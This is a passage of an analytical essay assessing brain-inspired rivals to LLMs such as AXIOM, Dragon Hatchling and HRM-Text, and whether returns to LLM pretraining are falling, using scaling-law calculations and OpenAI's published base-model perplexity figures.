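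| Pathway | neurons whose connections strengthen with use | Dragon Hatchling, on language; BDH-CQ, on ARC puzzles | active in September 2026 |
| Sapient | processes that run at different speeds | HRM, on ARC puzzles; HRM-Text, on exams | released HRM-Text in May 2026 |

Flourish is trying to reverse-engineer real neurons, and promises AI that needs only as much power as a laptop. It has raised $500 million, according to Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026). The Biological Computing Co. (2026) feeds images into living neurons and passes their decoded activity to existing AI models. The company says its technology strengthens those models rather than replacing them, so its success would not mean a rival had overtaken LLMs.

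The Thousand Brains Project follows the anatomy of the cortex most closely. Like Byrnes, its researchers think the cortex repeats one learning unit many times. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) describes software modules that each work like a cortical column. A module learns the shape of an object by moving a sensor over it, and exchanges what it has learned with other modules. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) gives the first quantitative demonstration of how Monty, the project's first such system, perceives 3D objects. The researchers describe Monty as a simple, first-generation implementation. A good result on this task would also be hard to compare with an LLM's scores, since LLMs don't learn objects by exploring them with a sensor.

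### AXIOM and the ten games

VERSES's AXIOM is easier to compare with other systems. *AXIOM* (2025) describes a game-playing program that uses active inference and has no neural network. In active inference, an agent keeps a model of the world, updates it after each observation, and chooses actions that should lead to preferred outcomes or provide new information.

AXIOM first sorts the pixels of each frame into objects by colour and position. It groups the objects into types and describes their movement with a library of simple motions, such as falling or bouncing. Another part learns what makes an object switch motions, such as a ball getting close to a paddle, and which events bring points. When nothing in the model explains a new observation well, AXIOM adds a category. Every 500 frames it looks for categories to merge, so that it can generalise from a few missed balls to the rule that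 a ball at the bottom of the screen loses points. It chooses its actions by simulating possible futures inside this model.

VERSES's researchers tested AXIOM on Gameworld 10k, a set of ten games they had built themselves. Each program could play a game for 10,000 steps, a tenth of the decisions that Atari 100k allows. The competitors were BBF and DreamerV3, a program that uses neural networks to learn a model of its environment. The table shows the average total reward over ten runs, including runs of two altered versions of AXIOM:

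| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM, one distance set by hand | AXIOM, seeking reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −76 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 34 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −18 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −22 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 234 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 209 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 189 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 231 | 216 |
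| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 192 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −38 | −43 |

AXIOM beat both competitors in six games, tied with the better one in two, and lost to both in the games Cross and Drive. The researchers write that it did at least as well as both in every game, but their figures contradict this. AXIOM still had a very large lead in Gold and Hunt, and it had at most 1.6 million parameters, while DreamerV3 had 420 million.

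However, the games suited AXIOM. Their objects are single-coloured, follow smooth paths and seldom affect one another, as AXIOM assumes from the start. BBF ran with nearly its published settings, which its designers had chosen for ten times as much play. The researchers confirmed that BBF and DreamerV3 do eventually improve at the games where they seemed to have learned nothing. AXIOM needed less experience, but each step took two to four times as long as BBF's 135 milliseconds. Updating its model took only 18 milliseconds a step, while planning took another 252 to 534.

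The altered versions of AXIOM help show where its skill came from. In one, the researchers set how close two objects must be to affect each other, and adjusted this distance for each game. With that one number set by hand, AXIOM beat both competitors in all ten games, including two it had clearly lost without it.

The other version chose actions only for their reward, not for what it might learn from them. It did better than the standard AXIOM in eight of the ten games. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, and exploration might help in longer games. But the curiosity that active inference calls for doesn't seem to explain AXIOM's success here. Merging categories mattered more. Without it, AXIOM's reward fell from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt.

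The researchers acknowledge that they built AXIOM's basic assumptions in by hand, and they leave Atari and Minecraft for future work. A score on Atari 100k would have been more informative than scores on another ten games of their own, because BBF's designers and many others had already competed on it.

### Dragon Hatchling is itself a language model

Pathway presents its design, BDH, as a link between transformers and the brain. *The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025) introduces BDH as a new LLM architecture and describes a network of neurons, each standing for something like a belief. If neuron *i* is active with strength X(*i*), it adds X(*i*) × σ(*i*,*j*) to the activity of neuron *j*, where σ(*i*,*j*) is the strength of the connection between them.

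The connections change while the model reads. They follow a rule the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed for brains in 1949, that a connection strengthens when activity in one neuron leads to activity in another. For example, suppose neuron *i* has an activity of 0.5 and its connection to *j* has a strength of 0.4, so it adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to *j*'s activity. The connection's strength then grows by the product of the two activities, 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, to reach 0.5. The next time *i* is equally active, it adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

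These changing connections are BDH's working memory, and they start from zero with each new text. BDH stores what it learned in training in a separate set of weights, which stay fixed while it reads. Kosowski and colleagues trained those weights with backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how each weight in a neural network should change. The version they ran compresses the changing connections into a form of linear attention for speed. BDH thus resembles a brain in how it remembers a text, but it learns language the same way other LLMs do. The researchers defer the question of how temporary memories might become permanent weights.

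The BDH paper reports that BDH rivals GPT-2-type transformers on language and translation when both have the same number of parameters and the same training data, at sizes from 10 million to 1 billion parameters. This is a respectable result for an unusual design, but a learner with human-like sample efficiency would have needed much less data to match the transformers. The paper also reports that BDH improves with size much as transformers do, whereas a non-scaling paradigm would be expected to improve faster with size.

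Kosowski and colleagues also conclude that Hebbian learning and neural circuits are plausibly sufficient for reasoning at the scale of the human brain. This is a very long extrapolation, because the brain has more than 10¹⁴ connections, at least 100,000 times the number of parameters in their largest model.

In August 2026 Pathway tested a descendant of BDH on the first version of ARC-AGI. *BDH-CQ* (2026) reports that the model solved 29.5% of the public puzzles within two attempts, at a calculated cost of $0.0007 per puzzle. The model reads a puzzle's examples and works out the rule in its memory, while HRM needs training on the examples first. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* compares the model with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored slightly higher at its low setting for about 11 times the cost. TechRadar's *Tiny 150M AI model runs 11X cheaper than ChatGPT*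 puts Luna's score at 34.2% and frontier models' scores at 97% to 98%.

The comparison with Luna favors BDH-CQ. Cognizant's transformer has half of BDH-CQ's 150 million parameters and solves about 76% of the public puzzles, although it trains on those puzzles' examples. Pathway had also trained BDH-CQ on a mixture of ARC-style puzzles, so its low price is for solving a kind of puzzle it had already practiced.

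Press coverage doesn't make clear whether the approach works at larger sizes. TechRadar reports that Pathway has seen the expected gains in models of up to 600 billion parameters. *Sözcük kullanmadan düşünen yeni yapay zeka, maliyet düşüşü vaat ediyor*, from Turkey's public broadcaster TRT Haber, describes a model of that size as a future plan. A 600-billion-parameter model would be 4,000 times larger than BDH-CQ, so an observer should wait for published results before believing TechRadar's version.

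### HRM-Text changed three things at once

In May, Sapient Intelligence (2026) announced HRM-Text, a language model that follows its puzzle solver, HRM. HRM-Text has 1 billion parameters and was trained on 40 billion tokens. The company says other developers need up to 1,000 times as much training data, but the usual range it gives for them, 4 to 36 trillion tokens, is 100 to 900 times as much. HRM-Text's training data still contains more than 200 times as many words as a thirteen-year-old has heard.

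HRM-Text scored 60.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and 56.2% on MATH, a set of competition math problems. It also scored 81.9% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI. Sapient describes these results as competitive with models several times larger. The Indian Express makes a much stronger claim in its headline, *What is HRM-Text, a new frontier-level AI model built from scratch*.

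The training cost about $1,500 and took 16 H100 chips less than two days, according to *HuggingFace CEO力荐，Bengio团队也押注* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. Even at peak speed, the chips could have performed at most about 2.8 × 10²¹ operations in that time, or one seven-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute.

It is unclear which change made HRM-Text cheap. The model keeps HRM's combination of a slow process and a fast one, but Sapient also replaced raw web text with pairs of instructions and responses, and changed the training goal from predicting every next token to producing a complete response. Instruction pairs look much more like exam questions than web pages do, so the data alone might account for a large part of the saving.

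To find out, someone could train an ordinary transformer of the same size on the same pairs, with the same goal and compute. A similar comparison showed that HRM's brain-inspired core contributed little to its puzzle scores. Sapient has released HRM-Text's weights and training code, which should make this test easier for outsiders to run. 量子位 reports that HRM-Text did not come from distillation, but outsiders should also check whether LLMs wrote any of the responses.

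### Rivals that don't copy the brain

Some of the best-funded alternatives to LLMs owe little to neuroscience. Yann LeCun's company AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a $3.5 billion valuation, according to Business Day's *AI start-up of former Meta bigwig bags $1bn in funding* (2026). LeCun wants to build world models, systems that learn how physical situations change and use that to plan. These models use a design called JEPA, which predicts a compressed description of what will happen next and leaves out unpredictable detail. IO+'s *Europe’s $1B AI bet* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that has to predict where a bouncing ball will go, but not its exact surface texture.

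LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* noted that AMI had no product or research result of its own when it raised the money. The closest thing was VL-JEPA, an image and language model that LeCun and several future AMI engineers had published in December 2025. It has 1.6 billion parameters and reportedly understands images about as well as the best models with 2 billion, while using 2.85 times fewer decoding operations. *Modèles monde* rated this saving as more impressive than the equal performance, but ordinary engineering can easily achieve a nearly threefold saving in one part of the work. A few months later, Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that new preprints from LeCun's circle had shown current models to be brittle.

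Two other startups are trying to improve sample efficiency. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports that Flapping Airplanes has raised $180 million and may try to replace gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that trains almost every neural network. The company estimates that people learn from 100,000 to 1,000,000 times less data than current models. Core Automation, founded by former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, wants models that need 100 times less data and keep learning from experience. If Flapping Airplanes is right about the gap, models that met Tworek's goal would still need at least 1,000 times more data than a person.

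A breakthrough at any of these companies could mean that LLMs have a serious rival. It would be weaker evidence for Byrnes's prediction, which is specifically about algorithms that work like the brain's.

### What rapid results would look like

To judge how fast a company is improving, an observer needs several results on the same test, each with the data and total compute that went into it. The most useful measure would be how much more compute a well-tuned transformer needs to get the same score. These invented figures show two companies that start with the same lead:

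| Date and model size | Extra compute a transformer needs, company A | Extra compute a transformer needs, company B |
|---|---|---|
| January, 100 million parameters | 3 times | 3 times |
| June, 1 billion parameters | 6 times | 1.5 times |
| December, 10 billion parameters | 12 times | no extra |

A company whose method might overtake LLMs can at first look the same as one whose method helps only small models. The small models that Pathway and Sapient have published so far could come from either kind of company.

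The transformer in the comparison has to be well tuned and recent. If a company spends a year adjusting its own system and an afternoon setting up the baseline, the result will reflect that difference in effort. An old baseline is also misleading, because MIRI estimates that the compute LLMs need for a given level of performance falls at least 16-fold a year. A company that cut its compute tenfold in a year might therefore be falling behind, even though its own graph looked impressive.

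People outside the company should be able to train the system themselves and get a similar result. Access to a finished model isn't enough, because it doesn't show what went into the training. The same algorithm should also succeed at very different tasks, such as language and robot control, without being redesigned for each.

Three such results within eighteen months would be hard to dismiss, though how short the intervals should be depends on the rival's starting point. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a brain-inspired method is pulling ahead. She expects such a series to appear over the next two years with a probability of 15% if one is, and 1% if none is. Seeing the series would raise her 10% estimate to about 63%.

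The record so far is much thinner. Sapient and Pathway each published two main results eleven months apart, but on different tasks. Sapient moved from puzzles to exams, and Pathway from language to puzzles. New tasks help show whether a method is general, but nobody can calculate a rate of improvement without a repeated test. Dragon Hatchling matched small transformers when given the same data. AXIOM showed the clearest advantage in learning from little experience, though on games that matched its assumptions. Its developer, VERSES, stopped its AI work a little over a year later.

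### Money, contracts and labels

Investors usually have to decide before there is much evidence. AMI was one month old and had 12 employees when it raised a billion dollars, according to DT Next's *Meta’s former AI chief’s startup valued at $3.5 bn*. The $3.5 billion valuation works out to about $290 million per employee. The investors were presumably paying for LeCun's reputation and a chance of an enormous return. Such a bet can be sensible even if it will probably fail, so a high valuation doesn't mean that investors expect the method to work.

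Several funding rounds may also reflect the opinion of one investor. Jeff Bezos has backed AMI, Flourish and Project Prometheus, another AI startup. GV, the venture arm of Google's parent company, has backed Flourish and Flapping Airplanes. If an observer starts with a 10% belief that a shift is happening, and thinks large rounds like these are 90% likely during a shift and 85% likely without one, seeing them should raise her belief only to about 10.5%.

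A commercial contract can also mislead. In February 2026, VERSES AI announced that both founders had resigned and that it would concentrate on near-term revenue (VERSES AI, 2026). In April it licensed its technology to a company called Prodigii, including access to AXIOM, which VERSES advertised as the world's first "digital brain". Prodigii was to pay $350,000 upfront and at least $125,000 a quarter for ten years, or $5.35 million in total (VERSES AI, *Prodigii Licenses VERSES® Technology*, 2026). Seven weeks later, VERSES announced that it was ending its AI operations, citing limited capital (VERSES AI, 2026), and the licence ended too.

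Labels are even easier to adopt. In Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*, AMI's chief executive Alexandre LeBrun predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world model company to raise money. "Brain-inspired" is also easy to claim, because it can describe a learning algorithm, a way of storing temporary memories or a loose analogy, and a company has an incentive to use it for all of them. An observer should ask which part of the system came from neuroscience and how removing that part changes the score.

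### Good results that outsiders would miss

A company with a much better algorithm might say very little about it. A September 2026 TechCrunch headline, which appears in ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), suggests that some of LLMs' challengers are already keeping their work secret. Secrecy by itself is weak evidence of a breakthrough, because companies hide failures as well as successes.

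Research companies may also have nothing to sell for a long time. LeBrun says AMI is starting with fundamental research, so people shouldn't expect a product in three months, as they might from an ordinary AI startup. A smaller team might not need customers or investors if its experiments fit on a few chips, which is one reason Byrnes expects the successor to large language models to stay obscure. Such a team would never appear on a list of well-funded companies.

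VERSES closed its AI work because it couldn't pay for the research, which doesn't show that AXIOM had reached its limits. The code for AXIOM and its games is public, so another group could still test the method on Atari. If that group succeeded, people watching only VERSES would miss the sign.

### Few of the companies' goals have dates

Outsiders could judge these companies more easily if the companies said what they expected to achieve and by when. The clearest dated goal came from AMI, which in March 2026 planned to grow from a dozen researchers to 50 within six months. Anyone can check that in principle, but it measures hiring rather than technical progress. LeBrun's prediction about world models had the same deadline, but it was about marketing.

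The technical goals are more relevant but have no such deadlines. Pathway plans to try BDH-CQ's approach on the second and third versions of ARC-AGI. In a September interview for *What Comes After Transformers?* (Lorica, 2026), Pathway's chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, was still promoting models that learn from experience. The Decoder's account of Core Automation gives no date for the hundredfold reduction in data. Tworek could turn that goal into a signpost by naming the LLM he will compare his model with, the tests he will use and the year he expects to succeed.

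## Falling returns to pretraining

Observers who can't see a brain-inspired company's progress can still track the LLMs it would have to beat. If pretraining stopped improving LLMs, they would be easier for a rival to overtake, and sceptics such as Byrnes would have a stronger case. But even when pretraining is going well, each extra unit of compute improves a model less than the one before, so falling returns alone don't amount to a stall.

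### The expected decline

Researchers track pretraining by its *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. For a single token, the loss is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 1/8 gives 2.08. The model's overall loss is the average over many tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers of different sizes on different amounts of text, then fitted one formula to the results:

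L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

- **L** is the loss at the end of training.
- **N** is the number of parameters, and **D** is the number of training tokens.
- **E** is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable, and many words could follow "she opened the".
- **A/Nᵃ** is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size.
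- **B/Dᵇ** is the extra loss that comes from limited training.
- **A** and **B** set how large those two terms are, while the exponents **a** and **b** set how quickly they shrink.

The 2022 fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. These constants describe one collection of text and the transformers of that time, so they can't predict the loss of a 2026 model, but they show the shape of the curve. The calculation below starts from Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their findings, and twice multiplies both its size and its data by 10. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations.

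| Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁷ | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

Multiplying N by 10 divides the size term by 10^0.34, or about 2.2, and multiplying D by 10 divides the data term by 10^0.28, or about 1.9. Each step that does both therefore removes about half of the loss above E. The first step lowers the loss by 0.12 and the second by 0.06, and each uses 100 times as much compute as the one before. Someone who saw only the shrinking gains might think scaling had failed, even though the loss had followed the law exactly.

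A better learning algorithm could change these constants. Lower values of A and B would shift the curve down, and higher exponents would make it steeper. Hoffmann and colleagues urge researchers to look for ways to raise the exponents. If both exponents were 0.5, halving the removable loss would take 16 times the compute instead of about 100 times.

The formula also explains how a developer's own choices could stall progress. Before 2022, developers followed earlier advice to spend most of any extra compute on larger models, and to add much less data. Gopher, for example, had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.99. Chinchilla was trained with about the same compute, but it was a quarter of the size, used more than four times as much text, and did better on a wide range of tests. By the formula, enlarging only the model and keeping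 the data at 300 billion tokens would never have brought the loss below 1.94, which Chinchilla reached with 70 billion parameters.

Companies now often deliberately depart from Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers train some small models on far more text because small models are cheap to run. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 14 trillion tokens would use as much training compute as Chinchilla, and the 2022 formula predicts a loss of 1.96, only 0.02 higher than Chinchilla's. The company would get slightly less from its training compute, but the choice is sensible because the model would cost about a tenth as much to run.

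### What would count as a stall

Pretraining could truly stall if the loss stopped following the curve. A developer would enlarge both the model and the data, keep data quality the same, and get far less improvement than she expected from smaller runs. The shortfall would have to be large, since Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a slight curvature in their own results and their methods disagreed with one another. For a model with 67 billion parameters, the recommended amount of training data was 1.7 trillion tokens by one method and 4.1 trillion by the formula.

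Pretraining could also stall if the loss fell as predicted but models got no better at anything people wanted from them. This is harder to judge, because the loss is an average over many tokens, most of which have little to do with difficult work. Suppose one token in 1,000 depends on solving a hard mathematical problem, and a new model raises the probability of the right token from 1% to 50%. The average loss falls by ln(50)/1,000, or about 0.004. Slightly better guesses about punctuation could produce the same fall. A small improvement in loss can therefore come with a large improvement in ability or none, so testers have to measure ability separately.

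### How the plateau claims began

In late 2024, journalists reported that laboratories were getting less than they had hoped from larger pretraining runs. That December, OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever told a machine-learning conference that pretraining as researchers knew it would end, because computing power was growing but the internet was not. His argument was about the supply of data, so it could be right even if the scaling law still held.

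GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, seemed to confirm the reports. No single cluster had enough chips to train it, so OpenAI spread the work over several. As Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, records, OpenAI charged 15 times as much for the text users sent to it as it did for GPT-4o, and 10 times as much for the text it wrote. Yet Josh You, an analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, believes that OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as a disaster, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

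GPT-4.5 disappointed people partly because they expected too much. GPT-4 used roughly 100 times the pretraining compute of GPT-3, while GPT-4.5 used about 10 times that of GPT-4, according to *Notes and updates on GPT-5*. By the 2022 formula, a hundredfold increase removes half of the removable loss, but a tenfold increase removes just under 30%. GPT-4.5 also competed with smaller models that had extra training in reasoning and coding, which the pretraining curve does not cover.

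*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a post by the blogger tmychow, compared GPT-4.5 with a trend drawn from Meta's Llama 3 models. Meta had released eight Llama 3 text models within eight months, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Over such a short period, differences in method should have had little effect, so the models' benchmark scores show roughly how much extra pretraining compute improves performance. Applying this relationship to a model with 10 times GPT-4's pretraining compute gives a prediction for GPT-4.5, which the real model matched or beat.

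The comparison is good evidence against a dramatic breakdown, but it makes GPT-4.5 look a little better than it should. OpenAI released that model almost two years after GPT-4 and had presumably improved its methods and data in the meantime. If the model had gained from those improvements as well as from its size, it should have landed above the line. The test also uses a slope from one company's models to judge another's.

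### GPT-5 and the step OpenAI did not take

GPT-5 came out in August 2025. The publication Transformer calculated that GPT-5 would have needed around 10²⁷ operations of pretraining to continue the hundredfold jumps of earlier generations. Instead, it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Many people took this as confirmation that scaling was over.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes the drop instead to OpenAI's focus on scaling post-training, the refining that follows pretraining. Epoch AI expected the company to return to larger training runs once it had learned to scale post-training productively. The lower figure for GPT-5 covers only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so the total compute behind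 GPT-5 was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

GPT-5's smaller training run shows how OpenAI thought it could best spend its money at the time. OpenAI may have judged that another tenfold increase in pretraining was worse value than reinforcement learning. The run doesn't show how well a much larger model would have performed, because OpenAI did not release one.

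The press mostly judged GPT-5 against the models people were already using. *New Scientist* reported that its modest gains suggested a slowdown, and the *Financial Times* asked whether AI was hitting a wall. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* argues that critics compared GPT-5 with rivals only a few months old, whereas they had compared GPT-4 with much older technology. On one composite of leading benchmarks, GPT-4 scored 25 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 69. By then, at least 136 models had scored higher than GPT-4, so users had experienced the improvement gradually.

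Broader measures of ability show no plateau for LLMs as a whole either. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-4 longest ECI lead*, GPT-4 held the top score for about a year, and no later model has held it for even four months. Epoch AI estimates that the top score has recently risen by about 14 to 15 points a year.

However, the index scores finished models, so it can't show whether pretraining was still contributing. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh (2025) argues that laboratories were building in skills one at a time, through reinforcement learning on tasks such as using a web browser or a spreadsheet. He also quotes the researcher Beren Millidge as saying that companies were spending billions of dollars on experts to write questions and show how to answer them. If much of the progress came from such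 training, scores could keep rising while the base models hardly changed, so judging pretraining's contribution requires looking at the base models directly.

### OpenAI's record of its base models

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's measurements of its base models since GPT-3.5. His post, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes the measure as one basis for industry-wide limits on development. The post is the most direct public evidence about the returns to pretraining, although it comes from the company that built the models.

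*Perplexity* is another way to express loss. It equals e raised to the power of the loss, so log-perplexity and loss are the same number. In the earlier example, the model gave the right tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, so the average loss is 1.39 and the perplexity is e^1.39, or about 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

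OpenAI measured its models on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it had kept out of their training data, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains. OpenAI's values can be lower than 1.69, the limit Hoffmann and colleagues estimated for their text, because code is more predictable than ordinary prose and the developers divide text into tokens differently. The last two columns below assume natural logarithms, the usual convention.

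| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, on the same test | 0.819 | 2.3 | 44% |
| OpenAI model with major mathematical results | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

The numbers between these points matter most for the plateau claims. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the graph as showing little difference between the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, he attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to post-training and reasoning. So people who said that pretraining had stopped producing better models were roughly right about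 most of the models OpenAI was selling.

Anyone who thought pretraining could no longer deliver gains was wrong. On the graph, GPT-4.5 has about the same log-perplexity as GPT-5.5, a model from 2026. So despite its disappointing reception, GPT-4.5 had a better base than GPT-5.2, which came later and was a better product. Log-perplexity then fell quickly starting with GPT-5.3, with a very large drop between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 and a further drop to a model that OpenAI has not released. The total fall since GPT-4, from 0.91 to 0.76, is almost twice the fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and most of it came in 2026.

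New abilities also appeared as the loss fell. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and Pachocki says groundbreaking results began once it upgraded to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. This counts against the second kind of stall, in which lower loss no longer brings more ability. But the lower loss may not have caused the results, since, as thezvi points out, many parts of these systems were improving at the same time. OpenAI could test this by giving an older base model the same post-training and problems.

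### What the series leaves out

OpenAI's graph plots loss against time, while a scaling law relates loss to parameters and data. Without knowing how much compute each model used, outsiders can't tell whether the 2026 models lie on the old curve, above it or below it. OpenAI might have got excellent returns from a better algorithm, or ordinary returns from an enormous increase in spending. It attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and says that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models, but it doesn't say how much each factor contributed.

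Nobody knows the floor for this test either (the value of E for OpenAI's code), and how impressive the fall is depends heavily on it. If the floor were 0.3, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would remove about a quarter of the removable loss. If it were 0.6, the same fall would remove almost half. With the 2022 exponents, which may not apply to code, the first case would need 6 to 7 times the compute and the second about 80 times. Pachocki expects progress to look slower on the graph as models approach the floor, even when small improvements bring large gains in ability. People could therefore misread a future flattening as they misread GPT-4.5.

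Using code as the test is also a limitation. OpenAI admits that predicting code is a poor guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what those models trained on. Later models could have the same problem in a milder form. If OpenAI put a larger share of code into its 2026 training data, its models would predict code better without necessarily getting better at everything else. Results on a few other kinds of text would help rule this out.

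Part of the flat stretch before 2026 might come from a change of *tokenizer*, the scheme that divides text into tokens. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 10% fewer tokens, each token would contain more to predict, and a model as good as GPT-4 would score 0.91/0.9, or about 1.01. A later model that still scored 0.91 would therefore be better than GPT-4. A single change of tokenizer in 2024 could not explain the steep fall that began with GPT-5.3.

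Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubts this but reports that OpenAI admits the test set is small. Microsoft had permission to use OpenAI's test data and has the same tokenizer. Its MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, well below GPT-4 and close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, which gives some outside support to the lower scores. But if the small test set is unrepresentative, both companies' results have the same flaw.

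Comparing other companies will be harder. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests reporting the loss per byte of text, which does not depend on the tokenizer. Companies would also need a common test set that none of them had trained on. Google and Anthropic have not published comparable figures, so the series covers only OpenAI and, at one point, Microsoft, and a stall at another laboratory could go unnoticed.

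Perplexity also doesn't measure anything that happens after pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. A low score does not prove that a model is accurate, according to Google DeepMind researchers cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. It also doesn't make a model pleasant to work with. In a review of GPT-6.2 Astra, thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* says the model solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what its user wants. Most of the feedback thezvi saw was negative. A similar reception for GPT-4.5 in 2025 helped persuade people that pretraining had stalled.

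### Slowdowns with other causes

If progress in base models slowed again, an observer would have to find out why, because compute could be growing more slowly while still reducing loss as much as the scaling law predicts. If pretraining compute keeps growing fourfold a year, as in the estimates that Kim and colleagues cite, the hundredfold increase that halves the removable loss takes 3.3 years. If compute only doubled each year, the same increase would take 6.6 years, so progress per year would halve even though the returns to compute had not changed.

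Such a slowdown is plausible at some point. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), the world's supply of AI computing capacity has grown about 1,000-fold since the start of 2022 because chip factories, electronic text and demand were already in place. The essay predicts that some of these advantages will run out. Engineering problems can also slow growth. OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said that the next tenfold increase after GPT-4.5 would require systems that tolerate hardware faults better. A rival paradigm that needed expensive hardware could run into the same limits on money, chips and engineering.

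Developers with plenty of compute could still run short of data. In the worked example, the last step needs 140 trillion tokens. With only 14 trillion, the loss could not fall below about 1.78 however large the model became, so 1.75 would be out of reach. Methods that get more from each token could lower that limit, but until they did, the curve would flatten. This slowdown is the most relevant one for a non-scaling paradigm, because a shortage of data would help a rival that learns from less of it.

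Benchmarks can make progress appear to slow when it hasn't. If one model raises a score from 50% to 90%, the next can add at most 10 points, even if it is a bigger advance. OpenAI says GPT-4 had largely saturated the benchmarks from the time of GPT-2 and GPT-3, so anyone who had kept using those tests would have seen progress nearly stop in 2023. New benchmarks avoid that problem but make it hard to compare new models with old ones.

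Finally, without compute figures, the models of 2026 can be read as evidence for or against falling returns. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, but there are no public estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026. A model that improves only slightly might come from a huge run with poor returns or from a small run that did well. Its price isn't enough to tell which, because price also depends on hardware, demand and how much profit the company wants.

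A useful test for falling returns would need figures that companies have so far kept private. For example, an observer might decide in advance to say that pretraining has stalled if two base models in a row each used at least 10 times the compute of the previous one, with enough good data, but lowered the loss by less than half as much as the company's own scaling curve had predicted. To check whether lower loss still leads to greater ability, testers could give the old and new base models the same post-training and compare them on tasks that neither was trained on. OpenAI probably already has much of the information for the first test.

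### A slower target without a pursuer

Even a stall that passed these checks would be little evidence that a rival exists. In the earlier example, a new system starts at an eighth of an LLM's ability and doubles twice as often, so it catches up in three years, or in 18 months if the LLM stops improving altogether. But the example assumes that there is a new system. Without one, the LLM would stay in first place even though it had stopped improving.

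Running out of data, money or chips would slow LLM progress whether or not anyone had found a better algorithm. Suppose an observer gives a 10% chance to the hypothesis that a non-scaling method is now improving faster than LLMs. She thinks pretraining has a 30% chance of stalling within two years if the hypothesis is true and a 25% chance if it is false. The first figure is slightly higher because slower LLMs are easier to outpace. Seeing a stall would raise her estimate to about 12%, and two years of steady progress would lower it only to about 9.4%.

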